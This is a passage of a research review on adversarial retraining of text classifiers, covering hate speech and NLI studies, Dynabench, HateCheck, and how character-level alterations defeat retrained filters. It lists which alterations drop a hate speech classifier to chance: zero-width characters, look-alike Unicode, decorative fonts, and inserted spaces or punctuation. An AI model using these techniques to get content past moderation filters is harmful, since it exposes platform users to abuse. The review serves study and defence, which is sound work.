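# Limits of adversarial retraining for language classifiers: why rounds of hard examples leave character-level ("syntactic") attacks unsolved

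## What are hard-example rounds, and what counts as a syntactic attack?

Adversarial retraining means training a text classifier further on inputs that people or programs made to fool it. It suits tasks where users have a motive to get around the classifier, above all hate speech detection. The retraining is often done in rounds. In each round, people write texts that the current model gets wrong, other people check the labels, and researchers retrain the model on the result. Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, tested classifiers that had already been through several rounds and found that they still failed when someone altered only the characters of a text, for instance by putting full stops inside words. They called these alterations "syntactic attacks", a term that other researchers use for quite different things.

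A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed list, usually with a score. A hate speech classifier has two labels, hateful and not hateful. Natural language inference (NLI), the other task on which researchers have tried hard-example rounds at length, has three labels, for whether the first of two texts entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Most of the classifiers in the experiments of 2019 to 2022 began as a general language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, a network that had already learned the regularities of language from a large body of text. Fine-tuning adapts such a network to one task. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) added a single layer on top of BERT to classify text as "safe" or "offensive", then adjusted the whole network on labelled examples. Adversarial retraining is more fine-tuning of the same kind,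 on harder examples.

Before text reaches these networks, a tokeniser splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. The network receives these pieces as numbers, so altering a character can change its input even when a human reader notices little or nothing.

### One round from start to finish

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) ran four rounds on hate speech with twenty trained annotators and produced the models that Bitton and colleagues later attacked. The first model, M1, was RoBERTa fine-tuned on eleven existing English datasets of hateful and toxic language, 468,928 entries in all. M1 was the target model of round 1, meaning the model that the annotators had to fool.

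At the start of a round, an annotator enters a text and immediately sees how the target model classifies it. If the model gets it right, the annotator can change the text and try again. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this procedure for natural language inference (NLI) in *Adversarial NLI*. They gave each writer a passage and a label and asked for a sentence that stood in that relation to the passage. Writers saw the probability that the model assigned to every label, so they could tell when a sentence came close to being misclassified and was worth revising. They had up to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds.

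What annotators attempt depends largely on their instructions. In round 1, Vidgen and colleagues let them devise their own tricks. In round 2, annotators received a list of known tricks. Three of the ten for hateful texts were kinds of misspelling (look-alike characters, stretched words, spaces between letters), so the rounds did include some altered characters. In rounds 3 and 4, annotators drew on real hateful content online. From round 2 on, half of the entries belonged to contrast sets, pairs of texts that differ by a small edit that changes the correct label. For example, an annotator might replace the minority targeted by an insult with "the local council". Annotators made these edits without live feedback from the model.

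Other people then check the labels, because when the model disagrees with the writer, the writer may be wrong, or nobody may be able to label the text with confidence. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues describe the aim as finding examples that the target model will misclassify but another person will not. Nie and colleagues showed every example that seemed to fool the model to two other people, brought in a third if those two disagreed, and discarded the example if the disagreement with the writer remained. In round 2 of the hate speech study, three to five annotators checked each original entry that had fooled the model, and an expert reviewed the disputed ones. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, fell from 0.815 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4. Vidgen and colleagues point out that the later rounds contained more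 implicit hostility, which people disagree about more.

The researchers then set aside a tenth of the new entries for tuning and a tenth for testing, and train the next model on the rest plus all the earlier data. Because the old data can outweigh the new, Vidgen and colleagues tried repeating the new entries and kept whichever ratio worked best on the tuning set: five copies of the round 1 entries for M2, a hundred copies of the round 2 entries for M3, and one copy of the round 3 entries for M4. About half of each test set came from annotators whose writing was not in the training data, which keeps a model from scoring well by learning one person's habits.

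Nie and colleagues built their test sets differently, using only verified errors of the target model. The target model from the first round therefore scores zero on that round's test, and this score does not measure how the model would do on ordinary text.

Finally, the new model replaces the old one as the target, and the annotators start over. M1 was trained on no hard examples, M2 on those from one round, and M4 on those from three. None of the four target models was trained on the entries from round 4, though Vidgen and colleagues trained further models on them for comparison.

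### Where the procedure comes from

The idea began in computer security, where Ruef and colleagues (2016) used a "build it, break it, fix it" strategy for writing secure programs. Ettinger and colleagues (2017) applied the first two steps to language, with one team building systems and another constructing examples that exposed their faults. Dinan and colleagues replaced the teams with crowdworkers, restored the fixing step and repeated the sequence. Workers earned points for offensive messages that the model marked as safe. From the second round on, a message counted only if it got past both the original model and the newest one, so workers could not score with a trick that an earlier version already caught. Dinan and colleagues collected three rounds of 1,000 examples each for messages judged without surrounding conversation.

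*Adversarial NLI* was much larger, with about 19,000 examples in the first round, 47,000 in the second and 103,000 in the third. In the later rounds, Nie and colleagues also trained several copies of the target model from different random starting points and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers could not just exploit the quirks of a single network.

On 24 September 2020, Facebook's AI group, now Meta AI, opened the procedure to the public with Dynabench, a web platform on which annotators could attack models for four language tasks. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) acknowledges earlier work and claims novelty only for the scale, the number of tasks and the use of a single platform. Vidgen's annotators started writing the same week.

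The platform has since moved to MLCommons, an engineering consortium that grew out of the MLPerf hardware benchmarks, according to its old code page, Facebook Research's *Dynabench*. (MLCommons' own announcement dates the launch of Dynabench to 2018, which conflicts with Meta AI's 2020 post.) The aims listed on the page of MLCommons' *Data-centric ML Research Working Group* include supporting existing Dynabench tasks and adding three new ones a year. It is harder to establish how busy the platform is today. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), all entrants in a contest to train language models on small amounts of text submitted their models through Dynabench, but they used it as a leaderboard and not for rounds of attack. The benchmark menu on MLCommons' home page, *Better AI for Everyone*, does not list Dynabench.

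### Three meanings of "syntactic"

Bitton and colleagues use "syntactic attack" to mean a character-level attack, which alters letters, spacing, punctuation or invisible characters but leaves the words readable and their meaning unchanged. Writing "soup" as "s.o.u.p" is one example. In linguistics, syntax is the way words combine into sentences, so a linguist would probably call this change "orthographic", a word Bitton and colleagues themselves use when they describe a benchmark by Eger and Benz (2020). Bitton and colleagues produced nine such alterations with AugLy, an open-source library. Three insert punctuation, spaces or zero-width characters, which take up no room on the screen. Three replace letters with decorative fonts, with similar keyboard characters such as "@" for "a", or with similar characters from elsewhere in Unicode, the standard character set. The other three simulate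 typing errors, run words together or split them apart. None of these alterations requires any knowledge of machine learning, which is a large part of why Bitton and colleagues regard the attacks as a practical threat.

Other researchers use "syntactic attack" to mean grammatical rephrasing, which changes a sentence's structure but keeps its meaning. The usual reference is *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer and colleagues, 2018), in which a program does the rephrasing. Bitton and colleagues group this work with the word-substitution attack of Jin and colleagues (2020), which swaps words for near-synonyms. Both attacks preserve the meaning and keep the sentence grammatical, and both require more understanding of the sentence and the task than inserting a full stop into a word.

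In NLI research, "syntactic" also refers to grammatical shortcuts that models learn in place of meaning. Nie and colleagues cite McCoy and colleagues (2019) among the evidence for such false patterns. A test for one of these shortcuts might pair "The cook near the waiter smiled" with "The waiter smiled". All the words of the second sentence appear in the same order in the first, so a model that treats this overlap as a sign of entailment will get the pair wrong. The test is meant to diagnose what the model has learned, not to get altered text past a filter.

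The claim that rounds of hard examples leave syntactic attacks unsolved is about attacks that alter characters. It could be true even if the rounds protected very well against rephrased sentences, so evidence about rephrasing does not settle it.

Suppose a classifier labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. All the versions of the review below are positive, so an attack succeeds if the classifier labels one negative.

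| Version | Text | What the attacker did |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The soup was excellent and we will come back. | Nothing |
| Semantic attack | The soup was so bad that we only ordered it three times. | Wrote the praise as irony |
| Word substitution | The soup was superb and we will return. | Exchanged words for near-synonyms |
| Grammatical rephrasing | We will come back, as the soup was excellent. | Rebuilt the sentence |
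| Character-level attack | The s.o.u.p was exce11ent and we w i l l come back. | Altered characters and spacing |

In the semantic attack, unlike the others, the attacker writes a new text that is difficult because of what it says. Meta AI's launch post gives the example of a rave about tacos "to die for" in which the writer adds that it "stinks" not to be able to return soon. In the word substitution, a program searches for a near-synonym that changes the model's output, though the new wording looks innocent to a human reader. A row for zero-width characters would look exactly like the original text.

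### How to read the scores

Suppose a classifier receives 100 posts, 50 of them hateful and 50 harmless. It flags 30 of the hateful posts and 10 of the harmless ones. Its accuracy, the share of all posts that it labels correctly, is (30 + 40) / 100, or 70%. Its recall, the share of hateful posts that it flags, is 30 / 50, or 60%. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, is 30 / 40, or 75%.

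F1 combines precision P and recall R in the formula 2PR / (P + R), which gives 0.67 for the hateful class. The same formula gives 0.73 for the harmless class, which has a precision of 40 / 60 and a recall of 40 / 50. Macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.70, and researchers usually write it as 70. In this example, macro F1 is close to accuracy, but the two differ more when one class dominates the test or when the classifier heavily favours one label.

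Random guessing scores about 50 in both accuracy and macro F1 on a balanced test with two classes. A classifier that labels everything hateful also has an accuracy of 50, but its macro F1 is only 33 because its F1 for the harmless class is zero. The test sets of Nie and colleagues have three balanced classes, so guessing yields an accuracy of about 33, and an NLI model that scores 35 is barely better than guessing on them.

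On a test that contains only hateful texts, macro F1 over both classes cannot rise above 50, because the F1 for the harmless class is zero whatever the classifier does. This probably matters for HateCheck, a suite of short test sentences for hate speech classifiers. Vidgen and colleagues count 3,728 entries in the full suite, of which 69%, or about 2,570, are hateful. Bitton and colleagues used 2,563 entries, apparently only the hateful ones, and their scores on unaltered text are all just below 50. They do not name the metric in their tables. They write of "accuracy" elsewhere, but they ran their evaluations on Dynabench, where the accuracy metric varies from task to task, according to *Dynaboard*, Facebook AI's account of the scoring system. If the metric is macro F1, a score of 49 on HateCheck means that the classifier caught nearly every hateful sentence, whereas the same score on a balanced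 test would mean that it was guessing.

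## How much do the rounds improve a classifier, and does the gain carry over?

After three or four rounds, a classifier makes far fewer mistakes on the kind of text that annotators wrote to fool earlier versions. Researchers disagree about how much it improves on anything else. Much of the disagreement arises because the main experiments used different tasks and numbers of rounds, and only some had a second group of writers produce ordinary examples for comparison.

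### Four rounds on hate speech

Vidgen and colleagues collected about 10,000 entries in each round and 41,255 in all, of which 54% were hateful. In round 1, 54.7% of the entries fooled M1. The share fell to 34.3% for M2 and 27.8% for M3, and was almost unchanged in round 4, when 27.7% of the entries fooled M4.

Most of this improvement was on harmless text. M1 wrongly flagged 64.6% of the harmless entries in round 1, and M4 wrongly flagged 23.7% in round 4. The models missed 49.2% of hateful entries in round 1, 29.7% in round 2, 35.1% in round 3 and 31.7% in round 4. By this measure alone, M3 and M4 were no better at catching hate than M2. (Vidgen and colleagues swap the hateful and harmless figures for rounds 1 and 4 in their prose, but only the assignment in their table adds up to the overall rates.)

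That verdict would be too harsh, because the attacks changed too. Annotators improved with practice and wrote more implicit or subtle abuse, which Vidgen and colleagues call animosity. It rose from 15% of hateful entries in round 2 to 29% in round 4. Over those rounds, animosity fooled the target models 46.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% for threats.

It is fairer to run every model on the same test sets. The scores below are macro F1, averaged over five training runs.

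| Model | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 44.84 | 54.42 | 66.07 | 60.91 |
| M2 | 90.17 | 66.05 | 62.89 | 60.87 |
| M3 | 91.37 | 77.14 | 76.97 | 74.83 |
| M4 | 92.01 | 78.02 | 75.89 | 75.97 |
| Trained on round 2 entries only | 80.73 | 76.52 | 77.43 | 74.88 |

On the round 4 test, the score rises from 60.91 for M1 to 75.97 for M4. If anything, this understates the gain, since the annotators of round 4 were aiming at M4 and not at M1. (The same bias works the other way on the round 1 test, where M1 looks worse than it is.)

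The gain was uneven across rounds. Training on the round 1 examples doubled the score on the round 1 test, but M2 is no better than M1 on the round 3 and 4 tests. Nearly all the improvement on those two tests came with M3, the first model trained on the round 2 entries. A model trained only on those entries, of which there are about 8,000, comes within about a point of M4 on the round 4 test. Annotators also received the list of known tricks and started writing contrast sets in round 2, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from fooling a better model and how much from these two changes.

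Some of the improvement may also come from learning what this team counts as hate, because M1's eleven datasets used different definitions of hate and toxicity, while all the later entries followed one set of guidelines. Vidgen and colleagues had no comparison group that wrote the same number of entries under the same guidelines without a model to fool, so their scores cannot show how much of the improvement came from trying to fool the model.

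More data did not always help. A model trained on all the data, including the round 4 entries, but without repeating any entries, scored 72.93 on the round 4 test. M4 scored three points higher without having seen any round 4 entries. Repeating new entries in training probably explains part of the gap, because M3 lost about two points on the round 3 test when Vidgen and colleagues trained it without repetition.

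### HateCheck

Vidgen and colleagues used HateCheck, a test suite by Röttger and colleagues (2020), to see whether the gains extended beyond their own data. Its sentences are grouped into 29 functional tests, each covering one ability. One test might contain sentences in which the writer quotes an insult to condemn it. A classifier that reacts only to the insulting word will get these wrong. The score for that test shows the weakness, whereas an average over a large mixed test would hide it. Eighteen of the tests cover distinct ways of expressing hate, and eleven cover harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. Röttger and colleagues chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people who work for non-governmental organisations.

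Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for M1 to 95% for M4. The best of the four models that Röttger and colleagues had tested themselves, the toxicity classifier of Google's Perspective service, reached 77%. It classified 90% of the hateful sentences correctly but only 48% of the harmless ones, compared with 95% and 93% for M4. A classifier that flagged every sentence would reach 69%, because that is the share of hateful sentences in the suite.

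Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck may not be a truly independent test. The list of tricks that annotators received in round 2 came from a review of much the same research as HateCheck, and it targets similar weaknesses. The team found no exact matches between their entries and the HateCheck sentences, and 21 when they ignored capitals and punctuation. That is too little overlap to explain the result, but the shared tricks could explain it, because annotators who practise a type of sentence for weeks prepare the model for that type even if they never repeat a sentence.

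M2 helps show how much this overlap matters, because it learned only from round 1, when annotators had no list. It recognised 91% of the hateful sentences and 67% of the harmless ones, or about 84% of all sentences. Much of the rise from 60% to 95% had therefore happened before the list existed, but M2 did worse than M1 on the harmless sentences. Only later models recovered on those, and they had also learned from the contrast sets and the harmless tricks on the list, so the overlap matters most for the harmless sentences.

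Vidgen and colleagues add that HateCheck has only "negative predictive power". A low score on one of its tests reveals a weakness, but a high score rules out that weakness only on short, simple sentences and does not guarantee good performance on real posts.

### Is it the attack that helps, or just more data?

A few thousand new examples may improve any classifier, even if nobody wrote them to fool a model. To test this, Dinan and colleagues asked a second group of crowdworkers to submit offensive messages without trying to fool a model. They collected as many messages as in their three adversarial rounds, added nine harmless small-talk messages for each offensive one in both sets, and trained models on each set. Their baseline was trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The scores are F1 for the offensive class.

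| Test | Baseline | Baseline data plus standard messages | Baseline data plus adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Standard messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial messages, round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial messages, round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial messages, round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The baseline scores zero because every adversarial message had to get past it. The other two columns allow a fair comparison, and the model trained on standard messages falls further behind with each round, missing nearly everything by round 3. The workers attacking the system also beat it less often each round, averaging 4.56 times out of five in round 1, 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3.

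The reason is that people write differently when they have to get past a filter. Based on a list of obscene words, 18.2% of the standard messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6% of the adversarial ones in round 1 and 1.2% in round 3. Dinan and colleagues also labelled 100 messages of each kind by hand and found that the adversarial ones used figurative language and negation nearly twice as often. Training only on standard messages therefore does little to make a model use cues other than swear words.

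In the upper two rows of the table, the adversarial model caught more of the offensive Wikipedia comments than the baseline (86% compared with 82%), but only 71% of the comments it flagged were offensive, compared with 85% for the baseline. One likely cause is that the workers wrote only offensive messages that looked harmless. The harmless training messages were friendly conversation that nobody had written to trigger a false alarm. Vidgen and colleagues had annotators try to trigger both missed detections and false alarms, which may be why M4 does not show the same imbalance on HateCheck.

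Dinan and colleagues then showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it with an offensive reply. One worker answered a person who loved to read with "reading the menu doesnt count". The gain did not carry over to this setting. Against the same model that had been through all three rounds, the average score went back up to 2.89 out of five. The model judged each reply on its own, so three rounds of practice on isolated messages could do little to help it catch replies that are insulting only in context.

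Nie and colleagues found a similar pattern in NLI on a much larger scale. In round 1, 18.3% of the examples annotators wrote caused a verified error in the target model. The rate fell to 8.1% in round 2 and was 8.6% in round 3, which added news, fiction and other unfamiliar kinds of text. For Wikipedia passages, the source of the first two rounds, the round 3 rate was 6.9%.

To separate the effect of the new data's quality from that of its quantity, Nie and colleagues replaced part of the ordinary training data with the same number of adversarial examples. The ordinary data came from SNLI and MNLI, the two large standard NLI datasets. On held-out adversarial examples, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 72.6% for round 1, from 26.1% to 42.9% for round 2 and from 27.1% to 42.0% for round 3. The gain hardly carried over to SNLI and MNLI, where accuracy changed by at most half a percentage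 point, sometimes up and sometimes down.

In the later rounds, part of the gain on the adversarial tests may come from learning habits of phrasing. Nie and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa on only the sentence the annotator wrote, without the passage it referred to. This model can't judge whether the sentence follows from the passage, so it can only pick up habits of phrasing, such as people's tendency to use negation when they write contradictions. Yet after training on all the data, it scored 46.3 on the round 2 test and 42.8 on round 3, while the full model scored 48.9 and 44.4. Nie and colleagues take this to mean that the tests are so hard that models can do no better than guess from phrasing. That may well be right, but the sentence-only model had scored only about 30 before it trained on adversarial examples, so those examples evidently contained phrasing habits that helped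 it on the tests. On the round 1 test, the gap between the two models is 24 points, and the improvement there looks genuine.

### A randomised comparison

In all these studies, the tests that favour adversarial training were collected adversarially. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a controlled trial to find out what happens on other tests. The task was to find the answer to a question in a short passage. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. One wrote questions to fool BERT, another wrote questions to fool a network called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All groups received the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each, so any systematic difference between the questions must come from the presence of a model.

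Kaushik and colleagues then built training sets of equal size. If three of the five adversarial questions about a passage had fooled BERT, one set received those three, a second received three of the five chosen at random, and a third received three questions from the group that worked without a model. The table shows the percentage of questions for which BERT found the exact answer after training on each set.

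| Test | Only questions that fooled BERT | Random adversarial questions | Standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier adversarial test written against BERT | 14.6 | 16.4 | 14.0 |
| Earlier adversarial test written against RoBERTa | 11.0 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia) | 42.6 | 51.9 | 56.4 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 27.2 | 37.5 | 41.2 |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 23.5 | 30.3 | 35.1 |

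Training on adversarial questions improved scores on adversarial tests, modestly for BERT and more clearly for RoBERTa, which went from 12.8 to 21.9 on the test written to fool RoBERTa. On twelve outside datasets, training on standard questions generally worked better, and for BERT the advantage was statistically significant on nine of them. The main exception across the networks was DROP, a dataset heavy in numerical reasoning, on which RoBERTa gained about ten points from training on the questions that had fooled BERT. DROP was also collected adversarially, so this gain fits the pattern that adversarial questions help on adversarial tests.

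The difference between the first two columns may be the most instructive result. Questions that had fooled BERT made worse training data than a random selection from the same writers, the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty itself made examples valuable. The question words may explain why. In the BERT comparison, 148 of the standard questions in the validation set began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial questions and only 50 of those that had fooled the model. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers stopped asking about them, and the model trained on their questions saw fewer ordinary questions about when things happened.

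Adding the original 23,100 training questions narrowed some of the gaps but did not close them. BERT then scored 47.6 on SQuAD when trained with the questions that had fooled it and 57.0 when trained with the standard ones.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round. Repeating the procedure is meant to lead writers to new weaknesses as retraining fixes the old ones, so that the rounds together cover more and more of the task. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this over 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make that affordable, they shrank the task to ten paragraphs from old books and a simpler version of NLI, in which a sentence either follows from the paragraph or does not. Crowdworkers wrote 550 sentences per round under each of three conditions: with no model, with a fixed model, and with a model retrained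 after every round.

The test sentences came from outside the three groups. Three of the researchers wrote 680 of them, and five specialists who were not on the team wrote the other 320. They worked without a model and aimed to cover many kinds of inference. Crowdworkers checked the labels, and the team removed 21 sentences because too few crowdworkers agreed with the writer's label.

After 20 rounds, the model trained on examples written against a continually updated target reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary examples, whose accuracy was therefore about 79%. The model trained on examples written against a fixed target scored between the two. Individual crowdworkers were right 93.2% of the time, so even with about 700 training examples per paragraph, the best model was nearly nine points below human performance.

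In the first four rounds, however, ordinary data produced the best model. After that, accuracy levelled off with ordinary data but kept improving with adversarial data, so the advantage disappeared. This partly reconciles the result with that of Kaushik and colleagues, whose adversarial training set contained only about three questions per passage. A few unusual examples may teach a model less than a few typical ones, and may become worth collecting only once the model has learned the typical cases.

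Wallace and colleagues also tested their final models on the "mismatched" part of MNLI, which draws on kinds of text absent from MNLI's training data, and on HANS, the test of grammatical shortcuts by McCoy and colleagues. On both, the models from all three conditions did about as well as each other and as the model they started from. So 20 rounds made a clear difference on new sentences about the ten familiar paragraphs, but Wallace and colleagues could detect none on either of these tests. They had hoped that the harder data would lead the models to learn NLI in a more general way. Ten paragraphs were perhaps too few for that, and an experiment with thousands might turn out differently.

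The gain also extended to ALBERT, a network that had played no part in the collection. When Wallace and colleagues trained it on the same three datasets, its accuracy was 83.1% with ordinary data and 85.8% with data from the updated target, a 16% reduction in errors. The reduction for RoBERTa was 26%, so some of the gain is apparently specific to the network that writers were trying to fool.

### Why progress may stall

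*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses mathematically whether enough rounds would bring a model's error down to zero if annotators could find every mistake it makes, and reaches a mostly pessimistic answer.

In their basic model, there is a fixed population of texts that matter, each with a correct label. Researchers can always train a classifier that errs on at most a small share, ε, of the mixture of texts they train it on. Annotators then return the classifier's errors in proportion to how often they occur in the population. The next training mixture combines the original data with the errors of all the classifiers so far. At the end, the classifiers vote on each text.

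If ε were zero, three rounds would be enough. Each classifier would correctly classify every text that an earlier one got wrong, so no two would be wrong about the same text, and at least two of the three votes would always be correct.

Suppose that ε is 1%, the original data match the population, and all parts of a mixture have equal weight. The first classifier errs on at most 1% of texts. Those errors make up half of the second classifier's training mixture. The second classifier may get at most 1% of the whole mixture wrong, so it gets at most 2% of either half wrong. It therefore shares at most 2% of the first classifier's errors, which is 0.02% of all texts, and errs on at most 2% of the population. The third classifier trains on three equal parts and may get at most 3% of any part wrong, so it shares at most 3% of the first classifier's errors (0.03% of texts) and 3% of the second's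 (0.06%). The vote is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong, so its error is at most 0.02% + 0.03% + 0.06% = 0.11%. In general, the error is at most a constant times ε², which is much smaller than ε when ε is small.

Further rounds may not improve on this. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds and any weighting of the parts, there are tasks on which the error stays on the order of ε². This happens because a classifier can forget in a later round what it learned in an earlier one. In an equal mixture of 20 parts, each part has a weight of only 5%, so a classifier that is allowed to get 1% of the mixture wrong could get 20% of one part wrong. In simulations on two popular datasets, they also saw progress stop after a few rounds.

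The number three should not be applied to real projects. The proof shows that progress can stall on some tasks, not that it must stall on hate speech. A round in the theory also reveals all of a model's errors, whereas 550 sentences reveal only a few, so the 20 rounds of Wallace and colleagues might amount to one or two theoretical rounds. Their gains after the fourth round therefore do not contradict the theorem, and the flat fooling rate between M3 and M4 does not confirm it.

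Two other parts of the analysis seem more directly relevant. The good result depends on a vote among all the classifiers, with no comparable guarantee for the latest one alone. Vidgen and colleagues replaced each target model with its successor, as most projects do. The theory also assumes at first that a perfect classifier exists. None exists where people disagree about labels, and Shirali and colleagues show that the collected data then concentrate on mislabelled examples. A text on which the writer and the model disagree is more likely than average to be mislabelled, and this matters more as the model improves. This is a danger in hate speech, given how far agreement among annotators fell between round 2 and round 4. Vidgen and colleagues countered it by sending disputed entries to experts, including 967 entries in round 4.

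In theory, researchers could get past this limit by running a sequence of rounds, combining the resulting classifiers by vote, and having annotators attack the combined classifier in a new sequence. Shirali and colleagues prove that two levels of this process reduce the error to the order of ε³, but they concede that it makes the work much more complicated and that further levels may be impractical.

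### What a test made of errors measures

Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to adversarial data collection altogether. As Shirali and colleagues summarise the objection, the method multiplies odd cases that happen to fool a model and crowds out easier cases that any competent system must handle. The dataset becomes less diverse, and scores on it become a poorer measure of real-world performance. The missing "when" questions in Kaushik and colleagues' study are a small example of this loss of diversity.

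The objection is a particular problem for tests. When BERT and RoBERTa are both trained only on SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa beats BERT by about four points on MNLI. On the adversarial tests of Nie and colleagues, the order depends on which model the annotators attacked. RoBERTa is far ahead in round 1, where they attacked BERT (47.6 to BERT's zero, which is by design). BERT is ahead in rounds 2 and 3, where they attacked RoBERTa (28.9 to 25.4 and 28.8 to 22.1), but this is not good evidence that BERT understands language better. A test made of one model's errors puts similar models at a disadvantage, so its rankings partly reflect how much each model resembles the target.

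Wallace and colleagues found that their adversarial training sentences were more varied than the ordinary ones. They contained more distinct words and word pairs, resembled each other less and had more complex grammar. They also offered fewer shortcuts, since a model that saw only the written sentence and not the paragraph guessed the label correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary data. The fear that writers would settle on a few unusual kinds of example therefore did not come true, at least over 20 rounds with a changing target model. With a single target and a single round, as in the study by Kaushik and colleagues, writers have less reason to move on once they find a kind of example that works.

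As another remedy, Kaushik and colleagues suggest having workers edit existing questions until they fool the model, instead of writing new ones. The edited questions would keep roughly the same mix of topics as the originals. Vidgen and colleagues did something similar with their contrast sets. Their test sets also include entries that failed to fool the model, which makes these tests less lopsided than tests made only of the model's errors.

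None of these remedies adds types of examples that nobody thinks of writing, and results on a set of older NLI stress tests suggest how much that matters. Each test isolates one difficulty, and Nie and colleagues ran them on RoBERTa trained with and without the adversarial examples. Adding those examples raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on antonyms by four to five points. Annotators had relied on numbers in 38% of the round 1 examples that Nie and colleagues analysed. Accuracy changed by only about half a point on negation and on sentences padded with overlapping words. On misspelled text, where RoBERTa already did fairly well, it went from 86.2% to 86.3%.

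## What happens when only the characters of a text are altered?

When a program alters the characters of the texts, a hate speech classifier that has been through several rounds of adversarial retraining loses most of what it gained from them. Bitton and colleagues tested five models from the study by Vidgen and colleagues on two test sets, first with the texts as written and then with each of nine automatic alterations in turn. On the larger set, under eight of the nine alterations, M4 performed about as poorly as M1 had on the unaltered texts, or worse.

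Bitton and colleagues call the five models "R1", "R2", "R3", "R4" and "All", and describe all five as retrained on adversarial data. The labels are ambiguous, but "R1" is almost certainly M1, the target model of round 1, which was trained without hard examples, rather than the model trained on round 1's data. Averaged over the four test sets of Vidgen and colleagues, M1 to M4 score 56.6, 70.0, 80.1 and 80.5. On what appear to be the same four sets pooled into one, "R1" to "R4" score 57.8, 70.0, 81.2 and 81.1. A model trained on round 1's data should have scored about 70. "All" is presumably a model trained on the data from every round, including the fourth.

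This makes it possible to compare the same classifier before and after the rounds, but Bitton and colleagues do not do so. Their charts average all five models, one trained without hard examples and four trained with them.

### Scores on the texts from the four rounds

The pooled test set has 4,120 entries, hateful and harmless. The scores appear to be macro F1, the metric behind the figures they match.

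| Alteration | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | All rounds | Change from M1 to M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.79 | 70.03 | 81.20 | 81.09 | 80.27 | +23.3 |
| Words run together | 56.47 | 68.74 | 77.67 | 78.27 | 77.30 | +21.8 |
| Zero-width characters | 35.04 | 50.73 | 51.04 | 48.96 | 46.87 | +13.9 |
| Look-alike Unicode characters | 47.65 | 56.16 | 56.26 | 58.06 | 59.34 | +10.4 |
| Decorative fonts | 42.23 | 50.08 | 55.75 | 51.10 | 50.43 | +8.9 |
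| Typing errors | 53.95 | 60.48 | 61.61 | 59.93 | 61.81 | +6.0 |
| Words split apart | 52.45 | 55.74 | 59.27 | 58.36 | 60.22 | +5.9 |
| Inserted punctuation | 43.34 | 50.48 | 48.53 | 49.23 | 50.74 | +5.9 |
| Inserted spaces | 43.05 | 51.97 | 53.65 | 46.89 | 45.84 | +3.8 |
| Look-alike keyboard characters | 52.43 | 56.21 | 52.39 | 52.36 | 56.17 | -0.1 |

Running words together does little harm and preserves almost all of the benefit of the rounds. With the other eight alterations, M4 scores between 47 and 60. Random guessing gives about 50, so the classifier is useless at the low end of that range. Its highest score, with typing errors, is better than guessing but still reflects a loss of 21 points.

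The change in the last column can mislead without the scores. Zero-width characters show the largest gain of the eight, yet M4 scores only 49. A classifier that gives every text the same label scores about 32 or 35 on this test, depending on the label. M1 started close to that level, and the rounds raised the score to that of a coin toss, an improvement nobody moderating a website would notice.

Almost all the improvement on altered text came in the first round. Excluding merged words, the average score over the other eight alterations is 46.3 for M1, 54.0 for M2, 54.8 for M3, 53.1 for M4 and 53.9 for the model trained on everything. On unaltered text, by contrast, M3 scored 11 points higher than M2.

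M3 was the first model trained on the misspellings from the annotators' list of tricks, but it made no large gain on the corresponding alterations. The score on look-alike keyboard characters fell by almost four points from M2 to M3. The score on inserted spaces rose by less than two points, then fell by nearly seven in M4. Entries with misspellings were probably a small part of round 2, but Vidgen and colleagues repeated the round 2 data a hundred times for M3.

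M4 loses 28 points on average over the eight alterations and M1 loses only 11.5, but M1 started at 58 and had little room to fall. M4 still does better than M1 under every alteration except look-alike keyboard characters, where the two are level, so its larger loss does not show that the rounds made the classifier more fragile. The rounds improve performance on ordinary text but leave performance on altered text low, which widens the gap between the two.

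The same alterations also lowered the scores of most NLI models that Bitton and colleagues tested towards 33%, the score expected from guessing among three labels, though a few models withstood certain alterations.

### Correcting the HateCheck scores

The scores on HateCheck, the second test set, apparently come only from its hateful sentences, since Bitton and colleagues report using 2,563 sentences, exactly the number of hateful ones listed in *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). The highest possible score would therefore be 50, so readers need to convert the scores before interpreting them.

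Recall follows from the published score in a few steps. Let r be the recall. There are no harmless sentences to flag by mistake, so precision is 1 and the F1 of the hateful class is 2r / (1 + r). The macro F1, M, is the average of this and the harmless class's 0:

M = r / (1 + r), and therefore r = M / (1 − M), with M written as a fraction.

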